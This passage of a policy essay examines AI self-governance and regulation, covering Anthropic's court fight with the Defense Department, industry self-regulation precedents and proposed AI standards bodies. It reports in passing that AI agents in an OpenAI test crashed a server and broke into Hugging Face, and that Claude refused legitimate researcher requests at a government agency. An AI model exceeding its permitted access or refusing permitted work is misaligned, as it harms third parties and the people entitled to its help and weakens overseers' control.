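American law has narrower exclusions. California's SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents for national-security reasons, and its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out the "lawful activity of the federal government". New York uses the same definition. Suppose the military used a model to select targets and a mistake killed 60 civilians. The death toll would exceed California's threshold of 50, but if the strike was lawful, SB 53 would not have required the developer to plan for it.

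Defence work can also escape the developer's own supervision. Anthropic made the Claude Gov models for national-security customers, but it cannot directly see how the Defense Department uses them, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). A monitor scores prompts for risk, but it cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic's limits on military use are contractual, and it has no technical means of enforcing them.

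The Defense Department has its own rules, such as a 2023 directive that called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous weapons. But the department can rewrite its directives, much as a company can rewrite its safety framework.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

Before 2026, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, accepted Anthropic's limits. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With these terms in force, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

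In autumn 2025 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that legislators had not written existing surveillance law with AI's abilities in mind. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

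Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from defence contracts. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

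Hegseth made a formal determination on 3 March, and the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from department systems within 180 days, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic told a court it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

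The government's main argument is that elected leaders should decide how the military fights because they answer for it to voters, Congress and the courts, and a software supplier does not. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department's other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Amodei accepted the general principle, writing that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but maintained that a supplier could still decline to offer its product for particular purposes.

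The government also argued that the limits made Claude unreliable. It cited an agency where Claude had refused researchers' requests and a possible military operation that Anthropic had said would breach its terms, according to a law firm's summary, Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the pro-administration America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argues that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military if it reserves control over lawful uses of a system that missions depend on.

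The concern that a model might refuse an order in combat is serious, but the evidence for it was limited. The refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the standard commercial version of Claude, and the California court found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Training can make a model refuse an order, but a contractual limit cannot. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, which would have ended its dependence on Claude without a ban on contractors.

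### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic brought two cases. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. On 25 September, a D.C. Circuit appeals panel ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | Defence procurement statute (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
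|---|---|---|
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted, in the court's view | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful |
| Position in late November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the government | Exclusion in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

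Judge Lin noted that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could secretly alter Claude after delivery and relied instead on a loss of trust. She found that the government's conduct contradicted any real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security days before he called it a threat, and his department kept negotiating with the company after the ban. Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair process beforehand. She added that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

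The appeals court was interpreting a broader statute, which covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that Anthropic did this by training Claude not to perform certain tasks, even without hostile intent. It also found that the department had skipped required procedures but that the error was harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, and Steptoe reports that she thought this statute also required malicious intent.

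Both courts accepted that the department could stop buying Claude, but they disagreed about whether it had punished Anthropic for speaking or reacted to its bargaining position. That question matters for free-speech law. It matters less for the dispute over self-governance, because on either account officials were pressing a developer to give up a limit it had set for itself.

### What the dispute does to the argument

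The case counts against the claim that a company's own limits always give way to money. Anthropic kept two of its limits at a possible cost of billions of dollars. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it, although competition from rivals in theory makes restraint harder. But Anthropic had already agreed to drop most of its other restrictions. Hegseth also said other vendors had never raised such concerns, so a rival could take the work and let the military use AI for the same purposes.

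Anthropic had not bound the department very firmly either. The department needed Anthropic's agreement to change the contract, but Anthropic could not see how officers used Claude, so it would probably have learned of a breach only from a leak or a news report.

Critics of self-governance can fairly answer that the Defense Department was acting as a customer with unusual powers, not as a safety regulator, and that a safety law might have worked well. But "all lawful uses" makes law the only limit on the military, and the main AI laws don't cover most of what the military does. Congress could close that gap with a statute on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Unlike a company's contract, a statute would bind the department whichever supplier it chose.

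The dispute also bears on how to design a regulator. An official who can stop a release can threaten to use that power for other ends, such as making a company remove a safeguard. That risk is a reason to limit emergency powers to specified dangers and let courts review them, as the FRONTIER Act would. It is a weaker reason to withhold those powers entirely, since the government used only existing laws to pressure Anthropic.

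On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

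Until the exclusion is lifted, contractors must remove Anthropic's products from defence work when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the ruling may let the government use a law aimed at hostile or compromised suppliers against American companies whose usage limits conflict with its needs. If the ruling stands, a developer that wants military contracts will have a reason to leave such limits out of its policies from the start.

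## Industries that regulated themselves under threat of legislation

The Defense Department used its power to press Anthropic to loosen its limits. Governments have also pushed whole industries to tighten their own rules without passing a law, because companies feared that one might follow. Those cases suggest a middle position between self-governance and external regulation, in which an industry can bind its own members while it expects something worse from the state.

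### Why a threat can produce restraint

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled self-regulation under threat of legislation as a game in stages. Companies first choose how much to restrain themselves. The public then decides whether a political campaign is worth the effort of learning about the issue, forming groups and lobbying. If the public campaigns, both sides lobby and the government sets a compulsory standard. Companies can prevent this by volunteering just enough restraint that a campaign is no longer worth the effort.

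In an invented example, a strict law would be worth 100 to the public and a campaign for it would cost 30. Let v be the value of the restraint that companies have already volunteered, and p the chance that the campaign succeeds. Campaigning gains the public p × (100 − v) on average, so it stops being worthwhile when that falls to 30. The least that companies must volunteer is therefore

v = 100 − 30/p.

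Suppose a law would require 100 units of restraint from an industry, campaigning for it would cost the public the equivalent of 30, and a failed campaign would leave any voluntary restraint in place. If the campaign is certain to succeed, companies must volunteer 70 to prevent it. The public is then no worse off than with the law, and the companies avoid the stricter standard. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett identify conditions under which self-regulation is better for both sides, counting the cost of lobbying. But if the campaign has a 60 percent chance of success, companies need to volunteer only 50. At 40 percent they need to volunteer 25, and at 30 percent or below, nothing. Election spending that cut the chance of a law from 60 to 40 percent would halve the industry's restraint in this example, even if no bill ever came to a vote.

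The model has some support from data on toxic chemicals. Companies cut their releases more where conservation groups had gained members, and Maxwell and colleagues treat that growth as a sign that regulation was more likely. Membership is an imperfect measure of this threat, because the same places may also have had customers and employees who disliked pollution. Innes and Sam (2008) list other reasons for voluntary cuts, including avoiding lawsuits, preventing boycotts, attracting fewer inspections and encouraging tighter standards that hurt rivals. Lyon adds in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* that pollution may be a symptom of inefficient production, in which case cutting it also saves money.

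Self-regulation of this kind faces two difficulties in AI. First, a factory that has installed a filter will probably keep using it after the threat of a law has passed, but a developer can withdraw a safety promise in an afternoon. Second, the model gives the minimum restraint needed from the industry as a whole, and each company would prefer its rivals to supply it, so the industry needs some way to hold its members to their share.

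### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

Within nine months of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, American nuclear operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company running a commercial reactor joined. The political scientist Joseph Rees told its history in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a title that refers to the executives' belief that one more serious accident, at any company's plant, could put them all out of business.

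INPO sends teams to each plant about every two years. The teams include staff borrowed from other operators, who can recognize a badly run control room. INPO grades the plant, and its president has presented the results to a closed meeting of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a poor performer knows that peers have seen its results. The public does not see the reports.

Nuclear operators have a financial reason, besides embarrassment, to care about their INPO grades. Their mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when setting premiums. Federal law also makes operators share liability for accidents, as few other industries must. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) notes that private insurers cover only $500 million per plant, less than the cover on one airliner. It describes the next layer as government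 insurance, but under the Price-Anderson Act the operators themselves provide it. If an accident costs more than the private policy covers, every operator in the country can owe more than $150 million for each of its reactors.

INPO also had a public regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's directors for changes in senior management, and the company's top executives left in 1988. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depended on the NRC, because an operator that ignored its peers might next face an agency that could close its plant.

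Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a decade later, according to the industry's own figures. The decline was not all due to INPO, since the NRC tightened its rules in the same years and operators lost money on every shutdown. Both bodies also missed the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid.

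American electricity companies in the 1980s were mostly local monopolies whose regulators let them pass reasonable costs on to customers. An operator did not lose customers by sharing its methods with another operator or spending an extra month training its staff. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, so they would have more to lose from peer review.

### Film and video games

In 1915 the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not protect films as free speech, which left states and cities free to censor them. The studios formed a trade association in 1922 and hired Will Hays, a former postmaster general, to lead it. In 1930 they adopted a production code that restricted depictions of sex, crime and disrespect for religion, but they often ignored it for the next four years.

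Hollywood studios began to enforce the Hays Code in 1934, when Catholic groups organized boycotts and federal regulation seemed possible. A new office had to approve each film, and a member of the studios' trade association that released one without the office's seal faced a $25,000 fine. Losing access to cinemas was probably the stronger sanction, because the big studios owned most of the best cinemas and would not show a film without a seal.

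Both the sanction and the threat later disappeared. A 1948 Supreme Court ruling led the studios to sell their cinemas, and in 1952 the court extended free-speech protection to films. The following year United Artists released *The Moon Is Blue*, a mild sex comedy, without a seal and made money. The code lasted until 1968, but producers increasingly ignored it or got exceptions. This history is close to an experiment because the code's text changed little for years, yet compliance fell when breaking it stopped being expensive.

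In November 1968 the American film industry replaced its Production Code with age ratings, months after the Supreme Court had indicated that states could restrict what children saw. The ratings give parents an idea of what to expect and leave cinemas to decide whether to turn children away, but they do not stop anyone from making or showing a film.

In December 1993, Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held hearings on violent video games. Lieberman then introduced a bill to create a federal ratings commission unless the industry set up a credible system itself. Publishers founded the Entertainment Software Rating Board in September 1994. The board can fine publishers, but they have more to fear from console makers and large shops, most of which refuse unrated games.

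The Federal Trade Commission tested the shops by sending unaccompanied teenagers to buy games rated for players 17 and over. In 2000, 85 percent succeeded. The figure fell to 42 percent in 2006 and 13 percent in 2010. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent games to minors, which greatly reduced the threat of legislation. The figure was still 13 percent in the commission's next survey, in 2012. So shops can keep following a rule for at least a year after the threat that produced it has faded, at least when they have already trained their staff to follow it.

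These ratings are a poor guide to whether an industry can regulate safety. The teenage shoppers tested whether shops obeyed the labels, not whether the labels prevented harm, and researchers dispute how much harm violent games do. What a label means can also change over time. Kimberly Thompson and Fumie Yokota found that films rated PG and PG-13 became more violent between 1992 and 2003. Most important, a rating costs publishers little, because they can still sell the game to adults. A comparable rule for AI would let a developer release a model immediately after labeling it "High" risk.

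The games board also depends on what publishers show it. In 2005 players found a disabled sex scene that the board had not known about in the code of *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*. The board changed the rating to adults only, and large chains stopped selling the game. The board could impose this heavy penalty only after outsiders had examined the product.

### Chemicals, and promises without penalties

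In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies feared much stricter laws, and in 1988 their trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada. Every member had to accept codes on matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. In its early years the programme had no outside checks and, in practice, no penalties.

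Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared toxic releases from members' factories with those from non-members' factories between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for each factory's size and industry. Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suggest that companies could join to benefit from the program's reputation while leaving the work to other members.

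Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later found more mixed results. In one 2013 paper they estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent. In another, they found that it cut the likelihood of accidents by more than two-thirds. One plausible reason is that an accident damages the company's own plant and reminds the public of Bhopal, while steady pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, voluntary programmes work better on harms that a company partly bears. In AI, such programmes would then do more to stop agents from exceeding their instructions, which customers dislike, than to stop a stranger from using a model to make a weapon.

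In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel followed American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had promised to audit themselves and report their own violations to the government. These plants were more likely to follow through when inspectors watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely to if they had bad records.

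Short and Toffel's third finding was that plants that made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment were less likely to keep it than plants that made it without one, which complicates the forestalling model. A threat may get a company to sign without changing what it does afterwards, and routine inspection seems to matter more. They conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

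| Industry | What it feared | What a member could lose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, from 1979 | Another accident, and closures by the regulator | Standing among peers, cheaper insurance and, through the NRC, its right to operate | Far fewer unplanned shutdowns, partly due to the NRC |
| Film code, from 1934 | Boycotts and censorship | Access to the studios' cinemas | Strict compliance until the studios sold their cinemas |
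| Film ratings, from 1968 | Local laws to protect children | Access to some cinemas and young audiences | Widely used labels whose meaning drifted |
| Video games, from 1994 | A federal ratings commission | Access to consoles and large shops | Sales of adult-rated games to minors fell sharply |
| Chemicals, from 1988 | Stricter law after Bhopal | Very little | Fewer accidents, but no better record on pollution |

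In nuclear power, film and video games, a gatekeeper could deny companies the insurance, cinema screens or consoles they needed. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program also arose from fear of legislation, but it had no gatekeeper. The Hays Code and the video game ratings board are counterexamples to the claim that only the state can bind a company, since private outsiders enforced both. However, they governed only what a product showed or who could buy it. The best example of self-regulation to prevent catastrophic accidents is INPO, the nuclear industry's own safety body, and it worked alongside a public agency that could close a plant.

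### The Frontier Model Forum and the planned standards authority

AI's closest equivalent to these bodies is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum publishes technical guidance, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. It cannot inspect or fine its members or delay their releases. As of July 2026, xAI was the only major Western developer outside the forum, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

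That month Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger body. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Developers would fund the body, and most of its board would be independent experts. At first, developers would volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could sell it in the United States.

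Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all responded favourably within a day. TechCentral linked their agreement to the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 model a month earlier, which it took as proof that Washington could switch off a model overnight. If that is right, the companies behaved much as the forestalling model predicts, offering an orderly system to avoid sudden government shutdowns.

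Industry's plans then stopped depending on the government. On 23 July the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator like FINRA. On 9 September Lehane wrote that OpenAI would help build common standards "with or without government support". He wanted to start by monitoring models for misaligned behaviour, including models used only inside a company, and said industry standards would complement federal law rather than replace it. Six days later OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

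The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the three companies would go ahead with the group without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a fuller account of that report, says the White House had drafted an order to create a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves first.

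The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors and specify how developers should keep promises they have already made. Its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself or leave that to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that no one had set out its enforcement powers either. No launch was publicly known by early December.

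Without such powers, the authority would resemble FINRA mainly in who pays for it. A developer could leave the authority and still release its model, whereas a broker that FINRA expels can no longer trade with the public.

Membership is another weakness. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations. If the authority asked its three members for an extra month of testing, Meta and xAI could use that month to win the members' customers. Some people in the industry have the opposite worry, that three large companies would write standards that keep open-model developers out. Both worries could prove right at different times, since members will leave if a standard burdens them too much but will be protected from competition if it mainly burdens outsiders.

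### A self-regulatory organization with a statute behind it

Thomas, a law student at Harvard, argues that Congress has to supply the missing parts. He proposes that it create a supervising agency and require every developer above set levels of computing power, revenue and research spending to join a single self-regulatory organization, which the Frontier Model Forum could become. Developers' fees would fund the organization, so it could pay market salaries without waiting for Congress to approve money each year.

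FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, shows how an industry body and a federal agency could share the work of regulation. It has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion. It writes detailed rules, inspects members and can fine, suspend or bar them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent and approves its rules. Major rule changes first go through public comment, which often takes a few months. Minor changes take effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Members can appeal penalties to FINRA itself, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

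In Thomas's example, a new model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk. The developer must then submit further tests before release, and poor results would require more safeguards or block the release. If the developer released the model anyway, the organization could suspend it and impose a fine with the force of federal law. If the organization did nothing, the agency could go to court itself. This scheme could meet all four conditions for a binding rule, because membership is compulsory, inspectors have access, suspension removes the gain from breaking the rules, and no single company can change them.

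He also thinks the scheme could pass, because companies would get uniform rules and help write them, while safety advocates would get enforcement. He wrote this in April 2026, before the elections gave the advocates more leverage. But like every bill in Congress, the scheme offers nothing to people who want no federal duties.

The design creates a conflict of interest because each member would have a seat on the board. With a dozen members, a majority of independent directors would require a board of at least 25. Finance has had a similar problem. In 1994 researchers showed that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding prices that ended in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide. FINRA's predecessor, in which those dealers had great influence, had not stopped it. Thomas replies that the SEC then forced changes to the predecessor's board, and that an agency could watch a dozen AI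 developers far more closely than 3,000 brokers. But each of those developers would have more political influence than almost any broker.

The US Constitution limits how much power Congress can give a self-regulatory body, because a private organization may exercise public authority only under government supervision. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI organization might likewise need a government official's approval before it suspended a model, which would delay its response in an emergency.

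### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long. Each company promised four layers of control:

- monitoring of its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for unintended access to other systems
- an internal team to check that this monitoring works
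- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that problems are fixed

The accord covers more of the industry than the planned standards authority does, because Meta and xAI signed it. It also names the danger that the summer's break-ins exposed. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no common auditor or testing method, and each company's auditor reports to a committee of that company's own board. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, and a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), reports that Trump described the approach as "self-policing". Like the companies' 2023 commitments to the Biden White House, the accord has no penalty for a breach.

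The accord contains an implicit threat of regulation. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the text states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. However, the threat was hard to take seriously because, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the vice president that same day praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

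Lyon, who helped build the forestalling model, later described in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000) how a government may offer companies a voluntary agreement because political opposition has made stronger measures impossible. Companies then give up little by signing, since they were not going to face the stronger measures anyway. The accord fits this account better than the forestalling model, because the administration had already dropped its draft order for a regulator after two chief executives objected, and both of their companies signed the accord.

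Officials have since added dates. At a meeting with them on 3 December, the signatories agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for internal controls by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have held the board committee's first meeting by then. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December, but they will find it much harder to judge the quality of the standards because each company's are internal.

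Companies have since signed other joint pledges. In November ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, joined six governments in a Paris declaration that promises some independent testing, early warnings and shutdowns when things go wrong. Google and Meta did not sign, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* found it unclear how anyone would enforce the declaration. On 4 December executives from several developers attended King Charles's launch of the Dumfries House Principles. Under these, developers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles are not meant to shape future regulation.

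### What antitrust law allows

Competitors that agree to hold back a product may violate the Sherman Act, the 1890 law against agreements that restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. A statute on joint research offers only partial protection.

In September four consumers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs may struggle to prove their case, because agreeing in public that the industry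 should slow down is not the same as contracting to do it. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the claim that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers.

*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. Amodei himself proposed a narrow waiver, but lawmakers and smaller companies suspected that even this would strengthen the largest developers, according to *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* (PYMNTS). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

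Officials from both parties doubt that companies need an antitrust exemption for ordinary safety work. Jonathan Kanter, who led antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department under President Biden, said the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. His present counterpart, Stanley Woodward, offered a meeting to any laboratory with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Woodward also pointed to a 2014 policy that lets companies share technical details of cyber threats. The department can also review a planned collaboration in advance and say whether it would object.

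That policy covers sharing information about a dangerous capability, but it does not clearly cover an agreement to hold back any model with that capability until March. The Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument in 1978, in a case against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned competitive bidding, saying that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that competitors cannot defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

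Antitrust law limits self-regulation in AI. The forum can share warnings and publish test methods with little legal risk, but an agreement on when to release models, where race pressure is strongest, would carry the most risk. Antitrust experts were still debating the question in mid-November in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). A statute would largely settle it. FINRA can hold rival brokers to common standards because Congress gave it that role, so the most useful kind of industry rule for AI may also need a law.

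### Few members, shared liability and a regulator in reserve

Frontier AI has so few leading developers that each can notice what the others do, and their chief executives could all fit around one table. Being few also helped the nuclear operators regulate themselves. Chemical companies were far more numerous, so one company's neglect was easy to miss.

AI developers are harmed to some extent by each other's accidents. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, for example, embarrassed the whole industry and helped bring on new bills. But the developers share little liability, and no law makes Google pay for OpenAI's accidents. Suppose Congress required each of five developers to contribute up to $2 billion after a catastrophe caused by any of them. If one developer had a 2 percent chance of causing one, each of the other four would face an expected loss of up to $40 million. Their combined expected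 loss of up to $160 million would give them a reason to inspect that developer. They would also have a reason to help it hide small accidents from the public, which is why INPO's confidential reports are easier to accept with the NRC on site.

The United States mostly lacks a federal regulator that could step in if AI developers fail to regulate themselves, although the threat of one has grown. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Democratic victories in November made safety legislation more likely. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. The delay is consistent with the idea that companies show more restraint when they want to forestall legislation, but Anthropic had its own reasons for caution and had asked for regulation when it was much less likely.

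California's threat is more definite. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that on 18 November Governor Newsom released recommendations for the state to set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout development and be able to order an emergency shutdown. The recommendations would also allow limits on using AI to design its successors. Newsom had already signed SB 813 and AB 1405, the bills on AI auditors and independent verifiers. Developers can now expect that at least one large state may write its own standards if voluntary ones fail. Broad federal preemption would weaken that threat and the industry's reason to restrain itself.

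Frontier developers also lack a gatekeeper like the one that made the film and games rules effective. Chip and cloud companies could fill the role by refusing to serve developers without a certificate. But Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Google invest in the developers, compete with them, or do both, and a joint refusal to supply a rival would risk another antitrust suit. Large customers are better placed because a bank or hospital could decide on its own to buy only certified models, much as large shops refuse unrated games, without needing an antitrust exemption. But that decision would not affect models that a developer never sells.

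## What internal structure can still change

Often only a developer's own staff could stop it from using a dangerous model internally, so it matters how the company organizes them.

Leaders can override internal structure, but the best argument that it is still useful is that they are often busy, badly informed or undecided. In those cases, structure can determine what the company does when nobody objects, alert people to dangers they would otherwise not hear about, and give people more to lose by ignoring advice.

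### No release without sign-off

Suppose a developer plans 20 releases in a year and its safety reviewers have time to examine only 17. If releases go ahead unless the reviewers object, the other three go out unexamined. Requiring the reviewers' signature on every release would hold those three back without anyone having to persuade the chief executive to delay them.

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice. He said its requests for more data before a final review had delayed models many other times, and that nobody had pushed back. Such requests delay a release only if it has to wait for the data. Kolter was describing his own committee, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and advocates critical of OpenAI's restructuring, notes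 that the public doesn't know when or why the committee used its powers.

The break-in at Hugging Face began with a test that continued by default. Not For Private Gain recounts that OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing on 7 July, and the attack came the following weekend. If unexplained activity had halted the test until a named manager approved a restart, someone would have had to justify continuing. The manager might still have approved the restart, because the responders did not yet understand what they were seeing.

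A chief executive who controls a sign-off rule can abolish it, or call the next release an "update" that needs no signature. One who wants to release quickly can also keep the rule and pressure the reviewers until they sign routinely. The rule is harder to get around if the reviewers do not depend on the chief executive for their jobs.

### A safety team that answers to the board

OpenAI's safety advisers owe their positions to the chief executive, as Caputo (2024) pointed out in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*. The company's Preparedness Team tests models for dangerous abilities and reports to the Safety Advisory Group. Under the framework Caputo examined, the chief executive appointed the group's members and chair after consulting the board. Membership rotated every year, and nothing protected members from dismissal. The board relied on these same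 people to tell it when to overrule the chief executive. If the team found a danger and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The 2025 revision of the framework did not change who appoints the group.

Caputo models his remedy on US agencies such as the Federal Reserve, the central bank. A president cannot dismiss its governors without cause, they serve staggered 14-year terms, and the bank funds itself with interest on the securities it holds. Caputo would have OpenAI's board ratify appointments to the safety teams and protect their members from removal. He would also give the teams dedicated funding that does not depend on the company's growth.

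The money would be easy to find. A $500 million fund, less than 2 percent of the $30 billion that OpenAI was seeking from investors in September 2026, would pay 100 people $1 million a year for five years. Independence would be harder to secure because a company's board can repeal the protections it gave its safety team, whereas a president who resents the Federal Reserve cannot rewrite the terms Congress set by statute. The board may repeal those protections if staff and investors demand it, as they demanded Altman's return in 2023.

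Caputo concedes that external regulation would still be necessary, and that the OpenAI board fight showed institutions alone might not be enough. He also accepts that protected safety teams would slow decisions and use resources that could go towards AI's benefits. His proposal would help most in ordinary disputes, where a chief executive wants to replace an awkward adviser but does not want a public fight with the board over it.

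### Protected disclosure

A board learns of a danger only if someone reports it upward. Protected disclosure lets an employee go around a manager who would rather not report it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) takes as its model the andon cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to stop the line without being punished.

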